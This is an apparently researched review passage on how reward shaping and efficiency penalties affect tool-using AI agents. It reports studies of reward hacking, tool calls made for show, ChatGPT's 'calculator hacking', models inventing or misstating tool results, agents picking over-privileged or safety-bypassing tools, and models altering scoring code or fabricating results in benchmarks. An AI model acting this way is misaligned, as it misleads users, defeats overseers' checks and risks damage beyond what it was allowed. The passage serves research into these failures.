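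### Agents that stopped finishing the task

In MultiToolEnv, the bonus led agents to waste calls, but they still answered. In another project from the same Stanford course, two students trained agents to repair faulty Python programs and found that shaping stopped the agents from completing the task at all. A network with about 7,000 parameters chose among eight actions, such as asking a language model for an edit, asking it for a new test, running the tests, and ending the episode. The language model did not change during training. The base reward was 1 if the network ended the episode with all visible tests passing.

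The students added eight shaping terms to encourage careful checking. The network earned 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for each test that stopped failing, 0.05 for writing a valid new test and 0.10 if a new test exposed a bug. It lost small amounts for repeating an action, for syntax errors, for writing redundant tests and for ending an episode without testing.

All five training runs with the shaped reward ended with a score of zero on 29 held-out problems. Training with a reward that only penalized resource use scored 78%, choosing actions at random scored 48%, and the language model solved 79% in a single attempt with no controller. The networks trained with the shaped reward spent 31% of their steps running tests and 4% ending the episode, compared with 8% and 19% under the resource penalty. Their episodes averaged 14.5 steps out of a maximum of 20, compared with 5.2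 under the resource penalty.

Four of the five networks learned to solve 80–90% of a smaller set of problems after about 9 of the 62 updates, but their success rate then fell to zero. The students think the networks learned to keep going because this earned more from the bonuses than finishing did.

The students had already tried to close one loophole by limiting the bonus for running tests to the first run after each edit, rather than every run, but the collapse happened anyway. They concluded that the other bonuses left enough to exploit, but they did not remove the terms one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. The increase in testing is hard to explain by the testing bonus alone, since it was only 0.02 per edit after the restriction. The score of exactly zero may also overstate the change. The final evaluation was deterministic, so if ending the episode was never the network's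 highest-ranked action, it could fail every problem even if it had repaired the code.

Running tests is one of the safest things a coding agent can do. Here it wasted computing time and left the programs unrepaired, but caused no other harm.

A language model has failed in much the same way. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer chemistry questions with tools such as molecular databases and calculators. One version of the reward was the fraction of a reference solution's calls that the model reproduced with the right tool and arguments. This reward did not penalize extra calls or depend on the answer. The model made 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions needed 3.15. Half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of episodes it ran out of calls before giving an answer.

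This was a coverage reward without the call budget that *Synthesize and Reward* uses to offset it. Dariani and colleagues fixed the problem by using the F1 score, which also falls when a model makes surplus calls:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matching calls}}{\text{calls made} + \text{calls in the reference}}.$$

If the reference solution has three calls and the model makes exactly those three, it scores 1. If it makes 18 calls that include the three, it scores 6/21, or about 0.29. With this reward, the model made 3.06 calls per question, hardly ever repeated a tool and always answered.

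The fix worked better here than in the coding project, where the students changed one bonus and left several others. But it relied on a reference solution for every training question, and for most open-ended work nobody has written down the correct sequence of calls.

### Calls that supply nothing

Designers sometimes add a bonus because a model has stopped using its tools. The tool reward for *S1-VL* (2026), a model that reasons about scientific images, gave full marks for making no calls, and the model learned never to make one. Its developers then added a bonus for making at least one call, gave no reward for making none, and reduced the reward after the first call. The model resumed using tools, and the reduction discouraged overuse. But the model can earn the new bonus by calling a tool and ignoring the result.

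In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), researchers gave a visual agent a bonus for successful tool use on top of its reward for correct answers. The agent quickly made more calls, but increasing tool use to 100% improved accuracy only marginally. The tools did help, since training without any from the start lowered the final accuracy. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more obvious sign of calls that didn't contribute to the answer. An agent often answered before calling the tools, which the researchers attributed to reward hacking during training.

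Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, introduced the term "tool-call hacking" for agents that research a question by searching several sources. They define it as earning high training rewards, by meeting the format requirements for tool calls and the objective for correct answers, while the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. Many research agents train on a reward of the form

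$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is for well-formed output, including the tool calls, $R_{\text{answer}}$ is for a correct answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An agent that makes a well-formed search, ignores the results and gives a correct answer from memory earns full marks. There is no explicit bonus per call, but the reward is no higher for an agent that reads what it found.

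Ma and colleagues limit the term to tools that retrieve information. A reader can usually see when an agent runs a calculation and then reports a different number, but cannot easily tell whether an agent that retrieved five web pages and wrote a plausible paragraph was influenced by the pages.

They describe two symptoms. One is that the agent settles on very few tools. They tracked this during training with a normalised entropy,

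$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$ and $K$ is the number of tools. The value is 1 if the agent uses all its tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. It fell steadily for an agent called DeepResearcher, which trained on the usual reward. When Ma and colleagues retrained this agent with more sources, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, the tool for reading the pages it had found. It also scored lower than the version with fewer tools on five of seven sets of questions, according to a language-model judge.

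A preference for one tool is weak evidence of hacking by itself. Web search may be the best source for most of these questions, and an agent could call only one tool and still read every result carefully. The lower scores make these explanations less likely, but they could also mean that the agent had too little training to learn about the new sources.

The other symptom is that changing the retrieved evidence does not change what the agent writes next. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" while leaving its structure intact. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next step. An agent trained with their own method identified the response as containing nothing useful and chose to try another tool. They report seeing this contrast consistently but present only one example and no rate, so the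 test shows convincingly that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

The search tools were harmless, but a reader who sees a search in the agent's record may trust the answer more because the agent appears to have looked it up. That trust is misplaced if the agent answered from memory and its memory was wrong.

### Paying for the use of evidence

Ma and colleagues propose Proof-of-Use, which rewards the agent for depending on the results of its tool calls. Every piece of retrieved evidence gets an identifier. After each call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the evidence it will use. The reward has three parts.

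Each step earns a citation reward of 1 if the verdict and citations have the right form, agree with each other and refer to evidence that exists, and −1 otherwise. The method averages these rewards over the steps, so extra calls do not add to the total.

The second part tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. If the agent said the results were helpful, the training program replaces the text the agent cited with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of a "yes" falls. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent earns 0.7, and if it stays the same, the agent earns nothing. If the agent said the results were unhelpful, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the agent earns more the further the probability rises. To save computing time, the main experiments tested only one step per attempt.

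The last part of the reward is based on the answer. A language model scores how well the cited evidence supports it, and as the agent's answers become more accurate during training, weight shifts from this score to whether the answer is correct. The total reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the output has the wrong format.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two question sets and tested it on those and five others. A language-model judge scored it 4 to 11 percentage points higher than the version of DeepResearcher with the same tools. The gains were smaller, 0.6 to 7.6 points, when measured by word overlap with the correct answers. The word-overlap results are safer to rely on, because the training reward also included a language model's judgments. Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt the new agent less, lowering its score on a biomedical question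 set from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

The new agent was also first trained on examples written by GPT-5, but these do not explain its advantage, because a model trained only on them scored lower than DeepResearcher on every set of questions.

These results show better answers and a more varied choice of tools, but not how much empty use remains. The second reward tests whether the agent's verdict changes with the evidence, not whether its answer does, so an agent could learn to judge evidence accurately and still answer from memory. An answer from memory can also earn the full reward for support if the cited evidence happens to agree with it. To measure how much empty use remains, the researchers would need to alter the evidence in many finished attempts and count how often the answer changed.

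Proof-of-Use also rewards the agent for calling a tool. Suppose the agent knows the answer and the last part of the reward gives equal weight to support and correctness. If it answers correctly without a tool, it gets nothing for citations, evidence or support, so its total is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. If it searches, cites the results properly, passes the evidence test with a score of 0.7 and gives a correct, well-supported answer, its total is (1 + 0.7 + 1)/3, or 0.9. The method discourages calls whose results the agent ignores, but it strongly favours making at least one call even when none is needed.

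### Calculator hacking in ChatGPT

Empty or misleading tool use has also appeared in ChatGPT. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a habit they call calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. This was the only significant new form of misaligned behaviour that they knew of in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 releases they studied.

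The behaviour was rare, according to the paper's appendix. GPT-5.2 did it in about one turn in 9,000 (11.0 per 100,000), and GPT-5.4 in about one in 2,800 (35.2 per 100,000). A language model with access to the reasoning identified the cases, so the figures depend on its accuracy. They cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic and exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others. The rate roughly tripled between the two models, but Williams and colleagues warn that the frequency of such behaviour often varies as much during one model's release as between models.

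They describe calculator hacking as a new form of reward hacking but do not say which part of the training caused it. A bonus for using the browser could produce this behaviour, since a sum entered in the browser counts as a call. So could other rewards, such as one based on judges who prefer answers that look researched. The case therefore shows that a deployed model can use a tool for show, but it is not direct evidence that a shaping term taught it to.

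Calculator hacking also differs somewhat from empty use, because the model may well have used the result of the calculation, which may have been correct. The harm came from misleading the user, who had reason to believe that the model had consulted a source. Someone who asks for a current price or a medical statistic might check a figure that the model had calculated, but accept one that it seemed to have looked up. The browser itself was not a dangerous tool, and doing arithmetic in it damaged nothing.

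The same appendix gives figures for a more common and more serious form of deception, in which a model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result that no tool produced. GPT-5.2 did this in 65.0 of every 100,000 turns and GPT-5.4 in 206.8, almost six times GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking. The user may then receive false information and a false account of its source. Williams and colleagues do not trace this behaviour to a particular reward either.

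## Penalties for calls, time and length

Designers usually respond to tool overuse by penalizing it. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 reduced tool calls by 18% to 68% in published tests, with accuracy unchanged or higher. But most of them only count calls, so a backup that protects someone's files gets the same penalty as a pointless search.

### What efficiency measures

An agent's efficiency is what it achieves divided by what it uses, so it depends on which resources the designer counts. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, measure "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls. Other designers count steps, tokens or seconds. Steps and calls differ because an agent can spend a step thinking or run three searches in one step. The most complete measure divides success by the combined total of what the calls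 and text cost and any damage the agent does.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old project folder on a shared server. Deleting the folder is worth 1 unit. There is a 1 in 200 chance that a colleague still needs the files, in which case losing them would do 100 units of damage. Making a backup first prevents the loss. Each call uses resources worth 0.01 units, as does every 1,000 tokens.

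| What the agent does | Calls | Tokens | Expected damage | Success per call | Success per 1,000 tokens | Success per unit of true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes at once | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Reasons at length, then deletes | 1 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| Makes a backup, then deletes | 2 | 600 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 38 |

Making a backup is the least efficient choice per call but by far the most efficient per unit of true cost. Reasoning at length ties for most efficient per call but is the least efficient per token.

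Trained agents show a similar trade-off between calls and tokens. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) describes agents that reasoned at length before acting and made few calls, over 70% of which succeeded. Agents that reasoned only briefly made more calls, and a far smaller share succeeded. A penalty on text length alone would push the first group towards brief reasoning and more frequent, less successful calls.

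Tool productivity can also rise as accuracy falls. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, one of the models that Wang and colleagues trained answered 39.1% correctly with 1.83 calls per question, for a productivity of 0.21. Another answered 25.0% correctly but made 0.78 calls per question, which raised its productivity to 0.32.

### How current penalties work

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, OTC, multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with extra calls. Let $m$ be the number of calls in an attempt and $n$ the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question so far. In the version for group-based training, if $n$ is at least 1, a correct answer earns

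$$R = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right).$$

If the minimum is one call, a correct attempt earns 1 with one call, 0.87 with two and 0.71 with three. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls it took. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the rewards for correctness and for making few calls instead of multiplying them, but the model then earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

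Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, object that a uniform penalty may discourage tool use on hard questions, where the agent needs it. Their method, EAPO, makes the penalty depend on difficulty:

$$R' = \left[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(m-n)}\right]R.$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, $d$ is the share of attempts at the question that failed, and $n$ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt in the current group. When the penalty strength $\beta$ is 1, as in the main experiments, one extra call reduces the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.37 if every attempt succeeded, but only to 0.84 if a quarter did. The method also forbids tools in at least two of every 16 attempts, to test whether the model can answer without them.

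The call budget in *Synthesize and Reward* is 1.5 times the number of calls in a reference solution, rounded up, so a one-call task has a budget of two. On a four-call task, the penalty for the first call over the budget is only 0.0125, compared with a maximum total reward of 1.3.

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) also set a budget for each task before training. A language model reduces a known successful attempt to its essential steps, and the number of those steps becomes the budget. Correct attempts earn between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how their usage compares with the budget. Repeated calls count twice toward usage, and missing half the needed evidence adds half the budget to it.

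### The case for charging

These penalties save many calls, and the agent often answers better too. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims with visual tools, tested OTC's efficiency term by removing only that term from the reward. Ye and colleagues tested their method on GAIA, a set of long tasks that require several kinds of tools.

| Method and test | Compared with | Score | Calls per question |
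|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model, factual questions | A model trained without the penalty | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model, average of nine benchmarks | Standard group-based training | 54.2 → 58.2 | 1.81 → 1.48 |
| *ToolSciVer*, two sets of scientific claims | The same reward without the efficiency term | Up 4.2 and 5.1 points | 1.05 → 0.74 |
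| Ye and colleagues, 27-billion-parameter model, GAIA | The model before this training | 51.3% → 57.4% | 10.66 → 5.20 |

The last row shows the effect of the whole training method, not just the penalty. The second row also reflects other changes to training, but Chen and colleagues tested the penalty separately. When they removed it, their model's calls per question rose from 1.99 to 3.49 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and its score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. In *ToolSciVer*, the efficiency term also halved response length, so calls and tokens can fall together.

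Many of the saved calls were useless. Ye and colleagues used a language model to review 221 attempts at GAIA tasks, and it labelled 68% of the calls removable. In a 9-billion-parameter model, more than half of the reduction came from attempts that would otherwise have reached the 20-call limit. Almost all attempts that reached the limit ended in a wrong answer.

Some criticism of these methods rests on little evidence. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that OTC lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition by 14.2%, from 23.3% to 20.0%. The competition has 30 problems, so this is a drop of one problem, from seven correct answers to six.

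Ye and colleagues found a more serious problem when they used OTC to train the 27-billion-parameter model. After 300 training steps, the model had almost stopped using tools, making 0.01 calls per attempt. The agents in MultiToolEnv similarly stopped when the penalty was high enough. OTC compares each attempt with the shortest correct one, so the standard becomes stricter as the agent makes fewer calls. With a fixed budget and a penalty for missing evidence, the model kept using its tools.

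A fixed budget can also be too tight. *Synthesize and Reward* reports that its model scored 22.4 on a test of multi-turn tool use when every call beyond the reference solution was penalized. It scored 29.0 when the budget included some slack and 25.0 with no efficiency penalty, so on this test the strict budget was worse than no penalty.

### A safety check counts as one call

In all these methods, the penalty for a call depends little or not at all on the call's purpose. Ye and colleagues class "re-verification of a confirmed result" as removable because it adds no new information. That makes sense when the task is to answer a question, but when the next command will erase a folder, confirming the path a second time may stop the agent from erasing the wrong one. A penalty for time can harm safety even more, since a backup may take minutes, and a penalty for text discourages reasoning about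 risks.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, tested whether the number of calls matches people's judgments of efficiency. They had language models book simulated taxi rides and asked annotators to compare pairs of successful attempts at the same task. From these choices they fitted a score,

$$U = 0.88^{\,e_{\text{calls}}} \times 0.78^{\,e_{\text{turns}}},$$

where $e_{\text{calls}}$ and $e_{\text{turns}}$ are the tool calls and messages to the user beyond what human support agents typically needed. A failed attempt scores 0. On new tasks, the score predicted the preferred attempt in 90.6% of the pairs that differed in turns. In the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, it was right half the time. Annotators preferred the attempt with fewer calls in 11 of these pairs and the one with more calls in the other 11.

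Although the choices split evenly, they do not seem to have been arbitrary. A second annotator judged 23 pairs of this kind and agreed with the first on 78% of them, which suggests that both were responding to what the calls did. Han and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks the travel time to several pickup points before booking. It makes more calls than an agent that guesses, but it is more likely to meet the user's requirements. In one of the recorded attempts, by contrast, the agent ran five searches for the wrong places before using the destination it had been given.

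This evidence concerns only usefulness, because the score excludes safety, and one person supplied most of the labels. But if the number of calls cannot distinguish useful checks from wasted searches when an agent books a taxi, it probably cannot do so when the checks prevent damage. The score also penalizes an extra message to the user about twice as heavily as an extra call, and an agent has to send a message to ask for confirmation before an irreversible action. Han and colleagues warn that an efficiency measure can discourage interaction even when a clarifying question would serve the user better.

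A budget with slack, as in *Synthesize and Reward*, lets an agent add a check without a penalty for the extra call. But another part of the same reward increases with the share of calls whose tools appear in the reference solution. If the reference has four calls and no backup, adding a backup lowers that share from 1 to 0.8 and the total reward by 0.04, which is more than three times the penalty for exceeding the budget by one call.

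### When a penalty removes a useful check

In the folder example, the backup actually uses resources worth 0.015, including its extra text, and can prevent a loss of 100. It is worth making whenever the chance of a loss exceeds 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700. The actual chance is 1 in 200, so the agent should make the backup.

Now suppose the designer trains the agent with a reward of 1 for a completed deletion and a charge of 0.05 per call. Deleting at once earns 0.95, and making a backup first earns 0.90. If losing a colleague's files does not affect the reward, the agent never gains from the backup, however likely the loss. If the loss makes the task count as a failure, the agent gains from the backup only when

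$$q > \frac{c}{r} = \frac{0.05}{1} = 5\%,$$

where $q$ is the chance of a loss without the backup, $c$ is the charge for the extra call and $r$ is the reward that a failed task forfeits. For any risk between 0.015% and 5%, the agent learns to skip a backup that it should make. Charging only the true price of a call, 0.01, lowers the upper limit to 1%, which is still twice the actual risk.

The limits are higher under the published penalties, which their designers tested on questions and mathematics rather than on deleting files. With OTC, an agent that makes the backup receives a reward of 0.87 once some attempt has succeeded with a single call, so the agent gains from making the backup only if skipping it ruins more than 13.4% of attempts. With EAPO, the figure is between about 36% and 55%, depending on how many attempts in the group include the backup. Neither method penalizes the backup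 as long as every successful attempt includes one. But 99.5% of attempts that skip it succeed anyway, and once one does, both methods judge attempts that include the backup against it and penalize them.

Subtracting the full 100 for a lost folder gives attempts with a backup the higher average reward, since a backup prevents an average loss of 0.5 and incurs a penalty of only 0.05. But the agent may still learn to skip backups if the training method divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose each group has 16 attempts, half of them with a backup. In 96% of groups no files are lost, and after the division the attempts without a backup score +1 and the others −1. In almost all the remaining groups, one attempt loses the files and scores about −3.9, while the other 15 score about +0.26 each. Averaged over all groups, an attempt without a backup scores about +0.95, so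 training still steers the agent away from making backups. Without this division, the average favours the backup.

### Missing evidence on safety checks

This step of the argument is untested. No published experiment seems to have trained the same agent with and without an efficiency penalty and counted how often it made backups, checked permissions or asked for confirmation.

Ye and colleagues' method removed calls from the 9-billion-parameter model, and the language model they used as a judge rated 21% of those calls as necessary. The 9-billion-parameter model's success rate hardly changed on GAIA but fell on four other sets of questions. This is only indirect evidence about safety, because the calls were necessary for finding an answer rather than for preventing harm.

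In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three models to write down a safety check when an action might be risky, and penalized turns longer than 400 tokens. In tests on harmful tasks before and after training, the checks grew from an average of 17 to 37 tokens per turn in Qwen2.5 and from 57 to 81 in Phi-4, but fell from 88 to 0 in Qwen3. Qwen3 was the only model whose turns averaged more than 400 tokens before training, which is consistent with the penalty having removed its checks.

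But Qwen3's harm score fell slightly, from 0.09 to 0.08, and its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 86% to 89%. The training also rewarded safe behaviour directly, and the paper reports no comparison run without the length penalty, so the penalty's effect is unclear. Shorter checks may also be good enough. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to detect harmful text with a single sentence of reasoning did about as well as those trained with full-length reasoning. That finding may not extend to tool calls, because an agent cannot learn by reasoning alone whether a colleague still uses a folder.

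A direct test of whether efficiency penalties make agents skip checks would need a comparison group trained without them, because agents can skip checks even when there is no penalty. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, rewarding only the outcome. The agents learned to solve the tasks, but in nearly every episode they broke rules such as the requirement to read a record before changing it.

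## Do trained agents choose the more dangerous tool?

Some trained agents do choose the more dangerous tool. In tests from 2026, several widely used language models picked a tool with more authority than the task needed, even though a safer one would have worked. To support the argument about shaping, a study would also have to show that training produced the choice and that one particular shaping term made the difference. No published study seems to have done this. The best evidence of harmful choices comes from models whose training only the developer can examine, while the agents that provide the best evidence about rewards had no dangerous tools.

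### Taking more authority than the task needs

The most direct test is ToolPrivBench, which Yang and colleagues built for *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. It has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. In each scenario the agent gets a request and six tools, any of which could fulfil it. Three have ordinary permissions and three have more authority than necessary. For a question about someone's calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another opens the whole workspace, including emails and files.

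Choosing a stronger tool would be sensible if the ordinary ones could not do the job. Yang and colleagues therefore kept a tool only if two language models both rated it sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded any scenario where an ordinary tool was inadequate. They also rejected descriptions that made the ordinary tools sound weak.

Each agent had up to five turns. Calls to the ordinary tools could fail for temporary reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The first column of figures below combines the rates for five kinds of excess authority, and the other columns show three of them separately.

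| Model | All scenarios | Needless administrator-level authority | Bypassing safety checks | Affecting more users or systems than necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
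| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these rates may not hold for the best current ones. Over-privileged choices were common but not inevitable among the models tested, with Claude 4.6 Sonnet making one in 14 scenarios and Qwen3-8B in 353.

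Every tool was simulated, so the agents did no damage, but a tool that skips an approval step is risky even if nothing goes wrong. The models that most often took too much authority were also especially likely to choose tools that bypass safety checks. This fits the idea that an agent can prefer a tool because of what makes it dangerous. These models were much less likely to choose tools that affect more people or systems than necessary.

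The study doesn't identify what caused the habit. Yang and colleagues suggest that general ability, training in tool use and safety training may all contribute, but they did not vary any of these across the eleven models. During the test, the agents also received no reward for finishing quickly, so if an efficiency penalty caused the habit, it must have done so earlier, by teaching them to associate broad authority with quick success.

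Ordinary safety training does not reliably stop agents from choosing over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests to two smaller models. Ministral-8B's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-request score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices reduced them in three Qwen3 models, so training can change an agent's choice of tool, whatever originally caused it.

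### When the safe tool fails

GPT-5.2 made most of its over-privileged choices after something had gone wrong. Of the 544 scenarios, it picked a stronger tool immediately in only 5, after trying one ordinary tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35 more. Several other models showed the same pattern.

Some of these choices are easier to defend than the first five. After two ordinary tools fail with connection errors, an agent has some reason to expect the third to fail too. But trying it would have taken almost no effort, and a connection error is not evidence that a task needs administrator access.

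A reward could easily teach an agent to escalate after failures. Suppose that, after a failure, an ordinary tool works on half of all further attempts and a stronger one on 95%. If the agent can keep trying until it succeeds, it needs 2 calls on average with the ordinary tool and about 1.05 with the stronger one. A penalty of 0.05 per call then favours the stronger tool by about 0.05, while an outcome-only reward favours neither. But if the agent has only one call left, the outcome-only reward favours the stronger tool by 0.45. An agent could therefore have learned to escalate without any shaping term.

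*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful one for the same job in each of 979 scenarios, in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent received increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline or a shortage of money. Under this pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases.

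Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's rate of choosing it from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the description of what the tool did and the warnings about it stayed the same. The model apparently relied more on the name than on the consequences.

These are clear cases of harmful choice, though only in simulation. The agents could never finish the job safely, so they had to either do damage or fail. The cleaning robot's choice is milder, because its brush works as often as its sweeper and only takes longer. Sehwag and colleagues also tested models that were already trained, and did not compare different ways of training them.

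Agents can come under pressure even without urgent messages. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents planning trips met fewer of the task's constraints when the task was longer or the tools were less reliable. The constraints they broke more often were user requests, so this is evidence more of declining reliability than of harm.

### Reinforcement learning and cheating

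To find out whether training matters, researchers have compared related models that received different amounts of reinforcement learning. So far, most of these comparisons have used tasks where an agent can cheat.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models a command line, Python and multi-step jobs that involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. Every job had an honest solution, but the models could also cheat, for instance by making up intermediate results or altering the code that measured their work. Thaman logged the commands they ran and the files they used, and counted how often each model cheated.

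DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%, the highest rate of any model. The two models have the same architecture and were pretrained on the same text, so neither the architecture nor the text can explain the gap. The gap appeared in all four types of job and is too large to be chance.

Comparing V3 with R1-Zero still does not isolate the effect of reward, because all of their later training differed. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may cheat more because reinforcement learning taught it to, or because it never saw the examples that taught V3 to behave well. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason.

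Other developers' models follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o cheated in 0.9% of runs and its reasoning model o3 in 11.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cheated in 0.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.6%. But reinforcement learning does not always lead to cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, although according to Thaman their training also included reinforcement learning as part of a broader programme.

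The cheats often saved work. One job took about eight tool calls to do honestly, but o3 found a file of precomputed answers and finished in two. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, in which a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12 while the opportunities for cheating stayed the same. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be reliable on its own. This would be expected if agents weigh a shortcut against the effort it saves, as the cleaning robot does. But the harder versions also had tighter limits on time and memory, which may have made honest success less likely.

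Thaman then restricted which files the agents could read, protected the scoring code and added checks on individual steps. The average rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. The models were unchanged, so they had fewer opportunities to cheat but were not necessarily less willing to do so.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* therefore links reinforcement learning to cheating, but not to choosing dangerous tools. The agents had the same few general-purpose tools throughout but used them differently. Altering a scoring program comes closest to real damage, and the same habit could be serious in a company that relies on such programs to catch faults.

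*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. It compares four pairs of openly available models, from DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. In each pair, the developer made the later model by training the earlier one further. The later model cheated more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, where the earlier model had already learned from reasoning written by models trained with reinforcement learning.

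The tests covered eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, a sales model used a tool to record confirmed orders and could meet its quota only by entering invalid sales. In another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending that its user switch to a rival assistant. Entering an invalid sale is a harmful use of a permitted tool, which is about as close as these tests come to harmful tool choice. On average, the rate of cheating rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding ones. The rise may have been larger in coding because developers had used many coding problems in training.

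Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. Some models may also not have realized that the invalid sales were off limits, since the cheating rate in the sales setting fell almost to zero when researchers told the models not to cheat in a specified way. Similar instructions had much less effect in the coding settings, so cheating there looks more like a trained habit.

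The researchers could not tell whether the models had been rewarded for cheating in training or had learned a style of reasoning that leads to cheating. They also had no access to the rewards used for the leading commercial models, so they could not attribute the cheating to any particular shaping term.

### Training on a known reward

Çağatan and Zhao trained their smaller models in the gridworlds on a reward they knew exactly. Before training, these Qwen2.5 models scored poorly on both the visible reward and the hidden performance function, with no sign of a gap between the two scores. The gap that appeared later therefore came from the training.

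One of the worlds, Boat Race, comes close to testing a progress bonus. The agent earns visible reward for crossing arrows in the right direction around a track, while the hidden function measures its progress around the track. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, much like the bicycle agent that rode in circles. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0.

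The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no training in this world, completed laps and averaged 24 on the visible reward and 48 on the hidden function. The visible reward therefore differs little between racing round the track and shuffling on the spot. Once the trained models had found the loop, they had little to gain by leaving it, just as the cleaning robot gains nothing by switching tools when both earn the same reward.

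A step penalty did more obvious harm in Island Navigation, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into the water. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake. Falling in ended the episode, so a model that fell in on its fifth step incurred only five penalties and got a higher reward than one that searched unsuccessfully for 50 steps and incurred 50. In one training run, the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the real goal, but in others it did not.

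Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways of improving the training, including more precise credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves. None solved the problem in their tests. But they did not retrain the models without the arrow bonus or the step penalty, so the mechanism by which those terms would cause the problem is plausible but not directly tested. The agents chose where to move, not which tool to use, and Çağatan and Zhao describe tests on agents that use tools as an important next step.

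### Search tools and refusals

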